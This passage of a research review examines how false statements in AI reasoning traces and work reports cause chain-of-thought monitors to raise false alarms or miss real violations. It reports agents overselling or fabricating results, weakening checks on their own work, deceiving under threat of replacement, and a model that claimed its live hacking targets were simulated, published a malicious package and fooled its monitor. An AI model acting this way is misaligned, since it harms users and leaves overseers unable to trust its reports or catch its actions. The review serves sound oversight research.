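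The researchers also tried the reverse on 50 clean traces, giving monitors another model's wrong answer to the same question, labelled as correct. The share of traces flagged was 58.0 percentage points higher than when monitors were given the true answer. In 82.9% of the new flags, monitors identified a step in the reasoning as the error, rather than the conclusion.

A monitor that treats the supplied answer as correct has good reason to infer that a conflicting trace contains an error, and the prompt required it to locate the error. But according to the labels, these traces contained no error, so the monitors' explanations of what was wrong were also confabulations. A person reviewing such a flag would see a specific, confident account of a mistake that isn't in the trace.

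A deployed monitor rarely has a certified answer, but it often has access to other signs of how a task ended, such as a passing test or a confident final report. If it relies on those signs in the same way, it will tend to miss false statements in traces that end well and report false statements that aren't there in traces that end badly. The experiment did not test this. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a wrong or physically defective reference answer, so even a trusted source needs checking. A claim check that returns a wrong result could mislead a monitor similarly.

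### False steps that leave the answer intact

The critical traces are the most useful for studying confabulation because monitors can detect the false statement only from the text. Without the reference answer, monitors flagged about half of these traces.

Most of the false statements in this group were harmless. In eight traces, the false claim appeared in an exploratory passage or a later step corrected it. One of these traces first gave the rank of a matrix as 1, then computed it correctly several steps later. In seven traces the claim was about a side issue, and in seven more it was a numerical or algebraic error that didn't change the result.

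Only two traces had an error in the argument that the answer depended on. In one, the question was whether a bridge mute raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency of a violin. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude, a different quantity, would fall. The mute's added mass happens to lower the frequency too, so the answer was right.

The study has only two traces in which a bad argument has a good result, far too few to show how well monitors catch them. This case most resembles a model hiding misconduct behind acceptable work. There is more data on harmless confabulations, though still only seven traces of each kind. Monitors flagged about 45% of the traces with a false side remark and 57% of those with a slip that made no difference. The lead author also had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 critical traces.

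Whether those misses matter depends on the monitor's job. A monitor that checks scientific work should catch a false side remark, but overlooking one does little harm if the monitor is looking for deception.

The results may not carry over to agents' claims about their own actions, such as the one about the 14 passing tests, because a monitor can't check those by redoing a calculation.

### Detectors that respond to the answer instead of the reasoning

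Hallucination detectors, which are separate from chain-of-thought monitors, score how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Many now take reasoning traces as input, so they might be able to recognise a false statement in one. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the detectors' scores depend on the reasoning or only on the final answer.

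The researchers edited traces in two ways, either replacing the final answer with the correct one or deleting the steps that announce the answer. Neither edit changes the earlier reasoning, so a detector that relies on that reasoning should perform about equally well after both. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong case higher than a randomly chosen right one, which is 50% for guessing.

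Several detectors failed the test, including RACE, which compares the reasoning across several attempts at a question. On object-tracking puzzles solved by Gemma 3 27B, RACE's AUC was 76.2% when every answer was correct and 54.7% when the answers were missing. On graduate-level science questions, the AUCs were 24.3% and 59.0%, so RACE tended to rank right and wrong cases backwards when the correct answers were in place. When the researchers revealed traces bit by bit, RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared.

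Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector called TRACT that ignores the answer and measures only the style of the reasoning, such as growing hesitation, irregular step lengths, and the overlap in vocabulary between ten attempts at the same question. Its AUC reached 84.1% in one setting but fell below 50% in another. Its success suggests that wrong answers often follow unsettled reasoning. But because TRACT doesn't check claims, it would have little to detect when a confabulation appears in a smooth, confident trace. The study's labels describe the final answer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a detector can recognise a false step.

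Reasoning can also make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on answers that models gave with and without step-by-step reasoning. Detection was worse with reasoning in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of model, prompt, dataset, detector and scoring rule. The models were small or old by current standards.

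In one example involving confabulation, a model that reasoned step by step about Walter Matthau's first film gave a wrong answer and wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, apparently without having consulted either. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. This kind of effect was worst for detectors that ask a model how sure it is. Detectors that compare several answers to the same question were less affected, since a model that invents an answer often invents a different one next time.

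Comparing answers works less well for single claims. Lu and colleagues tested three such detectors on individual claims in reasoning traces and checked by hand the claims that all three scored similarly. Some that the detectors had marked as hallucinated were true. The researchers suspect that detectors can do well on long texts because errors on individual sentences cancel out. A monitor judging a single statement can't rely on such errors cancelling out.

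### Monitors built to find the faulty step

Some researchers who built monitors specifically to find the first faulty step report much better results than the physics study. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted a general-purpose model to read each step as it appears and look for six kinds of fault, including calculation errors, logical fallacies and loops. It found the first faulty step in 92% of 600 faulty traces. With a plainer prompt that didn't list the kinds of fault, the same model found it in 59%.

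The figure is high partly because of the choice of traces. Only 200 of the 600 contained natural mistakes. The other 400 came from deliberate attacks, which often cause obvious faults such as endless repetition or an answer with no reasoning. The natural mistakes came from code prediction, logic puzzles and arithmetic, which are generally easier to check than expert-level physics. Logical fallacies were the hardest category, at 77%.

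The researchers also ran several monitors on error-free traces from ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematics solutions, and BIG-Bench Mistake, the logic and arithmetic problems. The table gives the false positive rate for each.

| Monitor | ProcessBench | BIG-Bench Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with six kinds of fault | 2.07% | 5.75% |
| Model trained to score mathematical steps | 3.63% | 41.09% |
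| GPT-4o regenerating and comparing each step | 59.07% | 53.45% |
| GPT-4o as a strict fact-checker | 84.46% | 90.52% |

The instructions probably account for part of the difference. Under the prompt with the lowest rates, the monitor had to judge only the current step and not treat guesses and questions such as "Maybe X is true" as errors. Under the fact-checking prompt, it had to decide whether an "answer" contained factual errors, but the researchers gave it unfinished traces, which may have looked wrong only because they were incomplete. The model trained on mathematics did well on mathematics but badly on other subjects, so a low false positive rate in one subject doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

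*VeryTrace* (2026) translates a trace into a structured language that a program can check, then tests how each step depends on earlier ones. In a small test on ProcessBench, it accepted 9.7% of faulty cases and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. Checking every step becomes slow on long traces, and steps that don't fit the structured language may still need a language model to judge them.

Using several judges also helps. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from *Hard2Verify* (2025), where people had marked every step. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is high only if both are. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus was usually right when it marked a step as wrong, but missed 37.5% of the faulty steps. Three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored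 82.3 after discussing one another's findings, 13 points more than the best of the three alone.

Most of that gain came from finding more errors. The judges often noticed different errors, so a majority vote did poorly. Pooling every error any judge found did about as well as discussion. These scores are not comparable with the 26.1% in the physics study, because *Hard2Verify* counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a judge that misses the original error can still earn credit for marking later steps wrong. On DeltaBench, which covers science, coding and general reasoning, the three copies scored only 61.5.

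A jury may also flag many traces that reached the right answer. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran one on 1,920 solutions to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. It reported at least one real defect in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (33%). Some of the flags on right answers will be confabulations that didn't affect the answer, and others will be mistakes by the jury. Nobody labelled the steps, so the study can't separate the two.

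### Long agent runs

Monitors do worse on long agent runs, even though the record includes the result of each action. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs by agents that were fixing software, using a command line or analysing biological data. Each step consisted of the agent's thought, its action and the result. Two annotators worked independently, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was.

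The researchers then asked six frontier models to find these mistakes. The best score for locating the first mistake was 26.8% on the faulty software runs, 32.3% on the command-line runs and 63.2% on the shorter biology runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's score on software from 21.9% to 48.7%, so it often got close without finding the exact step.

A developer could also get many false alarms or many misses from the same software runs, depending on which model monitors them. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the faulty runs, but its precision of 60.9% implies that it also flagged about 161 of the 294 correct ones, or 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct runs but missed 68% of the faulty ones.

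The last step of a run is little help in detecting failure, because it looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the software and command-line runs that failed. Training may help models find mistakes more than size does. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose models.

This study, however, defines a mistake as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led the agent away from any way of completing the task, so a mistake is not quite the same as a false statement. A bad plan can count even if every sentence in it is true, while a false claim to have run the tests might not count if the agent's fix worked anyway. If a monitor flagged the run because of that claim, the flag would count as a false alarm.

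## Do false statements make monitors suspect harmless models?

Many monitors don't reliably detect false statements. A monitor that does detect one still has to determine why the model wrote it, and confabulations cause false alarms when the monitor mistakes an honest error for deceit.

### From a false claim to an accusation

If an agent claims that all 14 tests passed but the monitor finds no record of a test run, the log may be incomplete, or the agent may have made a mistake or lied.

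Incomplete logs cause many mistaken accusations. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer had to correct or push back against an agent. The search flagged 29,896 episodes, and a second pass by the same model rejected 13,778 of them (46%). In 36% of the rejected episodes, or about one in six of all those flagged, the first pass had flagged the agent for not doing something that it might have done outside the chat log. These rates don't carry over to trace monitors, because the search looked for complaints from developers, not for deceit in reasoning traces. But any monitor that compares claims with a log can make the same mistake and flag a true claim.

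If the log is complete, the claim is false, and the monitor needs evidence of what the agent knew. The trace often contains none, so the verdict depends heavily on the monitor's instructions. *LH-Deception* (2025), a simulation of long interactions, instructs its auditor to report deception only if there is "a plausible intent to mislead for advantage". The simulation also puts models under pressure, for example to keep their credibility or secure funding, and the paper treats any false statement related to that pressure as strategic. A convenient confabulation would therefore count as deception, even though the instruction seems to exclude honest mistakes.

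The instructions can also affect how many flags are kept after review. When Tang and colleagues removed the descriptions of common mistaken accusations from the second-pass prompt, the second pass kept 74% of episodes, up from 56%. They checked 30 of the newly accepted episodes by hand, and 27 were false positives.

### Which confabulations look most like lies

The available studies don't count false alarms by the subject of the false statement, so any ranking is an inference from how monitors work.

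False claims about the agent's own actions probably cause the most suspicion of harmless models, since a monitor can disprove them using the log and the agent usually had the same record.

The most suspicious false statements, reports of actions the agent never took, may be fairly rare. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) classifies 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated what the agent had done or when. In 69.3% of cases, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after real edits and passing tests. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. A monitor would find plenty of real work in that log, making an innocent explanation more plausible. These claims come from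 work reports, not reasoning traces, and the sample excludes any that users failed to notice.

False statements about the model's situation are probably the next most likely to raise suspicion. Statements like "this is only a test" or "the user has already approved this" can look like excuses prepared in advance. But a monitor often can't determine whether such a statement is true. If it would flag the statement either way, the falsehood isn't the cause of the suspicion.

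A monitor can't use logs to check a model's account of its own reasoning. To catch a false account, it would need a sign in the trace, such as a guess followed by a derivation that leads neatly to the guessed answer.

Factual and arithmetic errors should cause the fewest false alarms per statement, since they rarely suggest a motive. They could still cause a fair number in total if they are much more common than other kinds of false statements.

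### A monitor that flagged almost everything

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often a trace monitor makes mistakes. They tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, three from the DeepSeek-R1 family and three from Qwen3. The questions, all multiple-choice, covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA) and moral judgement (part of the MMLU benchmark).

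Each model answered the questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The eight kinds of cue included a note that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, a metadata field that contained it, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.

The monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, then looked for misbehaviour in the model's reasoning and response. Its prompt listed several signs, such as copying, relying on cues and gaming the evaluation, and let the monitor add others. One listed sign was "fabrication to justify correctness", meaning the model guesses first and then presents an invented justification as a real derivation. The prompt also instructed the monitor to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient.

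The researchers defined over-sensitivity as the share of responses the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of cases in which the model kept its original answer despite the cue. They treated a model that kept its answer as having resisted the cue, so a flag on its response counted as a false alarm. They calculated a matching score for misses by multiplying the share of responses the monitor passed by the share in which the model switched to the cued answer.

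| Monitored model | Over-sensitivity | Score for misses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 30.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 55.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.7% | 2.5% |

Each score multiplies two overall shares instead of counting wrongly judged traces. The product is accurate only if the monitor flags models that resist the cue as often as models that follow it, which a useful monitor would not do. For example, if a model keeps its answer in 62% of cases and the monitor flags 88% of all responses, the over-sensitivity score is about 55%, but the share of cases with both a kept answer and a flag could be anywhere from 50% to 62%.

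The real flag rate seems to have been about that high. For Qwen3 14B, the published averages imply that cues changed at least 16% of answers. Since the score for misses was 2.3%, the monitor passed at most about one response in seven. It missed little because it flagged almost everything, so false alarms must have been common even if the score is imprecise.

Error rates also varied by monitor. Of the candidates the researchers compared, GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms, while GPT-5-nano raised few but missed more misbehaviour. These were small, cheap models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of stronger monitors.

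The study measures misfires in general, so the share caused by confabulation is unknown. The researchers didn't label false statements in the traces or compare traces that had them with traces that didn't. The paper's examples of misfires suggest other causes. In one, the metadata gave the answer as C, but the model treated it as possibly wrong and kept its own answer, B. The monitor still flagged it for relying on the metadata. In another, the monitor flagged a model's hesitant work on a chemistry problem as "circular thinking". In a third, the monitor flagged a correct answer because it conflicted with the planted one.

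Confabulations could still contribute to false suspicion indirectly. Lu and colleagues found that phrases such as "but wait" were about twice as frequent in traces with hallucinated answers. If a monitor treats hesitation as suspicious, it may flag traces with confabulations more often, even without detecting any false statement.

Some of the alarms counted as false may also have been correct. A model that guessed, invented a derivation and stuck to its guess would count as having resisted the cue, even though the monitor's prompt listed this behaviour as a sign of misbehaviour.

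### Alerts on real coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced far fewer serious alerts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session after it ended, including the reasoning trace, tool calls and tool outputs. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

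Even if every moderate alert had been false, fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories would have had a false moderate alert. Studies of coding agents find false reports far more often than that, so the monitor can't have been raising a moderate alert for every false report. In the one incident that Tarre describes in detail, the agent acted suspiciously. After an "Access is denied" error, it tried to disguise suspicious content and split the construction of a payload into steps that looked harmless.

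Tarre gives no figures for low-severity alerts, where ordinary false reports seem most likely to appear, or for the share of alerts that human reviewers rejected. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on real traffic. The low number of alerts is therefore good evidence that serious accusations were rare, but not that the monitor interpreted false statements correctly.

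False reports are much more prominent in Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real sessions. Transluce, a research organisation, took the sessions from its own work and from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each agent had oversold its work, meaning its messages would give a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the agent's evidence supported. Under its instructions, overselling counted whether or not the agent had "lied on purpose".

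The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own, but rated it severe in only 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Transluce separately found that agents weakened a check on their own work without permission in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions, and severely in 1.9%.

A case could count as severe because the agent's conduct was flagrant or because the consequences were serious, so the severe cases are not simply the lies. The judge was told to excuse an agent that misread a log or drew a wrong conclusion from a real signal. But if the agent had no source at all for a claim, the judge was to "treat it as fabrication, not error". Under this rule, the judge could count many confabulations as fabrication, since a model that confabulates often has no source for what it writes.

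In one of Transluce's worked examples, an agent was supposed to interview a user through a tool and record the user's decisions. The tool was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions. After each empty answer, the agent's reasoning trace named a choice the user had supposedly made. The agent then saved these choices in a file for other agents to follow. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted it had made them up.

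Transluce rates this case as severe. But the agent wrote the same falsehoods in its reasoning as in its report, and the example includes no line where it plans to mislead anyone. This evidence fits a confabulation at least as well as a lie. A monitor judging intent should be cautious here, even though the invented decisions clearly needed correcting.

To reduce false alarms, Transluce had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case for the agent's innocence in each severe case and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. Transluce does not report how many verdicts the model overturned. The clearest figure for rejected flags in real use is therefore still from Tang and colleagues, who rejected 46%, but their review did not test for lies.

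Yang, He and colleagues measured a similar error. They annotated 435 work reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the agents' records and had it search for such claims. According to the annotations, 21% of its flags were wrong when it was given a simple request, compared with 9% when it used a more detailed procedure called FaithDetector.

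In one of FaithDetector's false alarms, an agent reported that a standard installation command had created a particular file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while FaithDetector flagged it because the log contained no direct confirmation. A monitor that treats every unconfirmed claim as false will therefore also flag some reasonable inferences.

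### Separating mistakes from lies

Human reviewers can agree on whether a model was deceptive if they have evidence of what it knew. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers labelled 50 responses to coding tasks in which a model might actively deceive the user. They judged whether the model gave a misleading final answer despite recognising that the task was infeasible or had conflicting constraints. They agreed on 92% of the responses, and a third researcher decided the rest.

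Real sessions often don't contain enough evidence for this test. In the sessions studied by Tang and colleagues, the model that labelled the episodes could not determine the cause of about 48% of agents' inaccurate reports about their work.

An alternative is to change the model's incentives. *DecepEval*, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, has two versions of each task with the same facts. One version is neutral, and the other adds a reason or opportunity to deceive, such as a threat of replacement. Ordinary errors should be about equally common in both, so an increase in false statements from the neutral version to the other is better evidence of deception than the rate in either version alone.

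On long tasks, the rate of responses judged deceptive rose from 1.5% in the neutral version to 47.8% under pressure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 58.3% to 83.3% for Claude Opus 5. Xu and colleagues count all of these responses as deception, but the facts change during the long tasks and the agent has to revise its earlier records. Some of Claude Opus 5's 58.3% could be cases in which the agent lost track of a change. The increase is also an imperfect measure of deception, because pressure might make a model more careless.

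The judge in *DecepEval* rarely disagreed with people, but when it did, it was more likely than they were to report deception. The disagreements were mainly about whether an agent had quietly withheld information. Three cases in 100 are too few to show a general bias, but a bias toward reporting deception would cause false alarms.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses activation probes to look for "knowing falsehoods", or statements that the model believes are false. It does not try to detect deceptive intent. A perfect detector of this kind would not flag a confabulation that the model believes.

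It is difficult to establish what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* uses clear information in the model's context, such as a tool result, as one kind of evidence, but an agent can overlook a tool result in a long session. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't label a statement as knowingly false just because it is false, since models are often mistaken. A detector trained on such labels could learn to flag confabulations as lies.

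None of these studies compares matched harmless traces with and without a confabulation, so they do not show how many extra false alarms confabulations cause.

### When a flag on an honest mistake is correct

A false claim about completed work may deserve a flag whatever the agent intended. If an agent writes that all 14 tests passed when it never ran them, and a developer merges the code because of that claim, the code is untested whether the agent lied or made a mistake. Yang, He and colleagues describe an agent that reported a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check referred to an older version of the software. Across the cases they traced, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

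Some researchers go further and call such claims deception. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) classify 86 incidents as "Deception", their category for unsupported claims that an agent has taken an action or investigated a problem. Their definition does not mention intent. *AI Deception* (2025) argues that some hallucinations can count as deception without inferring intent. To distinguish these from errors that happen to benefit the model, the paper considers whether the behaviour is reproducible and optimised. On this view, an agent that learned in training to report success regardless of the facts could be deceptive even if it never planned to mislead anyone.

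There are good reasons to flag these claims, but weaker reasons to give them the same label as lies. A developer can fix an honest mistake about the tests by running them and correcting the report, but evidence of deliberate deceit is a reason to investigate the agent's other work too, and perhaps to stop using the agent. If a monitor labels both as "deception", the developer can't tell which response is needed.

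The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect misleading reports or lies. Suppose a monitor flagged only the SWE-chat sessions in which Transluce's judge found overselling, and flagged all of them. It would raise no false alarms about misleading reports by that judge's standard, but if it were meant to detect lies, every flagged session in which the agent had made an honest mistake would be a false alarm. Those could be up to about a third of all sessions.

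## Do false statements hide real warning signs?

Confabulations could also lead a monitor to pass a trace it should flag, either because the monitor accepts a false reassurance or because it misses an admission buried among harmless errors. Researchers have studied false reassurance far more than buried admissions, mostly in models that were arguing for a conclusion rather than making innocent errors.

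### Justifications that grew with training

The most direct experiment on reassurance is in Howe and Carroll's *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025). They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to behave in one way, then gave it written principles for doing the opposite.

The experiment had five versions. In one, training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, such as asking for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, it rewarded the model for always preferring one side of an everyday choice, either between a safe option and a risky one or between a reward now and a larger reward later. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones as examples of what to do and what to avoid. They did not penalise the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, so it had no direct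 incentive to disguise anything there.

They then tested the model on about 60 new prompts per version, with the opposing principles in its instructions. For example, a model trained to take the immediate reward was told to follow principles that favoured long-term benefit. Over the ten rounds, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly misread them or played them down in their traces. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so lead to social change.

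The monitor was an untrained copy of the same small model. It read the principles, the trace and the answer, and judged whether the answer kept to the spirit of the principles. The researchers also ran it without the trace and counted the violations it detected then but missed after reading the trace. That count rose over training in all five versions. When they replaced the monitor with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the count stayed between 0 and 2 out of 60 throughout training.

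The rise is hard to interpret because it is a count, not a rate. The models broke the principles more often as training went on, so there were more violations to excuse, and some of the rise could have occurred even if the traces had become no more persuasive. The count also leaves out any cases in which the trace helped the small monitor catch a violation it would otherwise have missed. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. Even so, the small monitor repeatedly reversed a correct verdict after reading the trace, which is the error that falsely reassuring traces would cause.

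### How far this carries over to innocent error

These traces show motivated reasoning because training had settled the conclusion before the model read the principles. Howe and Carroll distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, since a model could believe a distorted argument and report it accurately. In the four versions with everyday choices, the researchers asked the model to state the answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which encourages this kind of argument. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

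Many of the justifications contain no false statement of fact. For example, one model defended choosing an immediate reward by suggesting that it might not need the larger one in a year, which is a weak argument but not a confabulation.

Innocent errors such as confabulations should mislead a monitor less often than motivated arguments, which always favour approval. A confabulation may make a harmful action look safe, but it may also make the action look worse or be irrelevant to it.

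However, a confabulation that does make an action look safe may be harder to detect. The monitor in this experiment could see both the principles and the answer, so a careful reader could notice that they conflicted. If an agent wrongly writes that a customer database is only a staging copy, the monitor may see nothing that contradicts it.

The effect also shouldn't depend much on whether the agent is sincere, since the monitor reads the same words either way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) held agents' actions fixed and found that false claims of progress made model judges accept more failed runs. Warnings reduced this effect but didn't remove it. An agent that wrongly believes it has made progress could mislead a judge in the same way, although it wouldn't be choosing its words to persuade.

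### A false claim about a simulation

In one real incident, the reassuring statement was Claude Mythos 5's false claim, repeated in its trace, that it was acting in a simulation. The model was taking part in a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

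Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incident. One of them, built on Claude Opus 4.8, is designed mainly to detect sabotage but should also catch unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the trace was included, and about 50% when the researchers removed the trace and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The original instruction about having no internet access was presumably still in the input after the trace was removed, so that instruction alone doesn't explain why the monitor flagged so few actions with the trace included.

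Removing the trace removes everything in it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the false claim. Anthropic attributes the result to the talk of a simulation, which it says led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in its first account of the incident, in July 2026. Because the model kept writing that its targets were simulated, that account said the model apparently believed it. The later assessment concluded that the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

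Whether the claim was a confabulation depends on how sincerely the model believed it, and the evidence is mixed. The belief was reasonable at first, given the instructions. In replays where the researchers inserted an unmistakable notice that a host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route for uploading the package, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

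Weaker evidence had much less effect on the model's actions. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step about as often as before. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way only three times.

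Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but the model gave contradictory answers when questioned, so at least some of those answers were not honest reports of its beliefs. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning, while its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* used the term motivated reasoning. The trace seems to fit both descriptions in the sense used here, because it contained a false statement that the model may have believed, and the model then explained away evidence against that statement to continue.

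False reassurances did not always stop the same monitor from flagging harmful actions. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after wrongly assuming it was part of the exercise. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack, probably because Opus 4.7 had written that the website and its users were real. In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the false statement hid the fact that made the actions harmful.

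### Technical errors that judges accepted

In both of those cases, the model had a course of action to defend. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing honest mistakes in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They asked three open reasoning models to look for security flaws in code, then had people label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The models had no evident reason to mislead, so their false technical claims were probably honest mistakes.

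A jury of three OpenAI models judged the same analyses, and each model saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. People had labelled 34 analyses incorrect, but the jury gave that label to only 4 of them and accepted the other 30 at least in part. On the analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury's label matched the human one 42% of the time, compared with 53% if every analysis had been labelled correct.

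One of the errors concerned null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the programming language C. The model claimed that null characters inside a text could make a program set aside too little memory for it. This is wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. For a 5-character text, the program would set aside 11 bytes, enough for two copies and an end marker. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis.

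An independent expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either person's labels was only about 0.15. A stricter prompt, which required jurors to quote code to support each condition for a flaw, did not solve the problem, because they then labelled almost none of the analyses as correct.

The jury was grading analyses, not looking for misconduct, and the comparison had no version without the trace, so it is unclear how much the models' explanations persuaded the jury. The claim about null characters also made safe code look dangerous. An error that hid a warning sign would have to do the opposite, such as describing an unsafe program as safe. But the null-character case is evidence that a monitor can accept an honest technical error even when it has everything needed to reject the error.

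### Would a stronger monitor solve the problem?

The difference between the two monitors in Howe and Carroll's experiment suggests that a stronger monitor would mostly solve the problem. But a monitor that flagged every answer would also score zero on their count, because no trace could lead it to approve one. Flash-Lite flagged most responses in the study by Yang, Wu and colleagues, though under a different prompt. Howe and Carroll don't report how often it wrongly flagged answers that followed the principles.

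Some evidence suggests that Flash-Lite was making real distinctions. In a separate part of the experiment, it rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, and the two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. The researchers also tried the small Llama model in this role but disagreed with many of its verdicts. Flash-Lite still made occasional mistakes. For example, it accepted the argument about perhaps not needing a reward in a year.

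Howe and Carroll argue that developers can't afford to run a large reasoning model over everything, and that they usually monitor with models much smaller than the ones being monitored. Having a small monitor read every trace and pass suspicious ones to a larger monitor would reduce the cost, but the larger monitor would never see traces that the small one judged harmless because of their justifications.

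The expense part of the objection now looks weaker. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models, so resisting these traces did not require an especially large monitor. OpenAI has also used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions, and Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 in the first stage of the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident.

Developers can also partly solve the problem with escalation by basing the first stage on something other than a judgement of the model's argument. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The model's argument can't change whether such a scan finds an address. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan had picked out. The search found all four known incidents, including one that an earlier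 search by an AI agent had missed. But this approach works only if developers know what to look for, and this search took place long after the harm.

Cost may not be the main obstacle, because even strong monitors can be misled. Opus 4.8 is far more capable than either monitor in the 2025 experiment, yet it passed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions. This may be because a monitor needs to be stronger than the model it monitors. Flash-Lite was more capable than the small Llama model, while Mythos 5 belongs to Anthropic's most powerful class. Howe and Carroll also say it is unclear whether future judges will catch motivated reasoning in models of comparable size.

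The jury's mistakes are harder to explain this way, because one juror, GPT-5.4, was probably much stronger than the open models it was judging. The other two jurors were weaker than GPT-5.4, however.

The kind of statement may matter as much as the monitor's strength. A monitor can notice that an answer breaks a principle just by comparing two short texts. Rejecting the claim about null characters required working out how several functions behave, and rejecting the claim about a simulation required weighing evidence spread over more than 1,800 actions. A stronger monitor is better able to do this work, but it may not do it unless something suggests that the claim is false.

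Developers might not notice this weakness in their usual results, because Shiromani and Richter (2026) found in *A False Average* that a monitor's average accuracy can hide poor performance in cases where only the trace reveals the misbehaviour. A policy report by Davies and Bearman (2026), *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, notes that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to. It recommends that developers publish results for a scenario involving biased reasoning, comparing monitors that see only the trace, only the actions, or both.

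### Warnings lost among harmless text

There is much less evidence on whether false statements hide real admissions from monitors. No study appears to have added innocent false statements to harmful traces and measured whether monitors then missed an admission.

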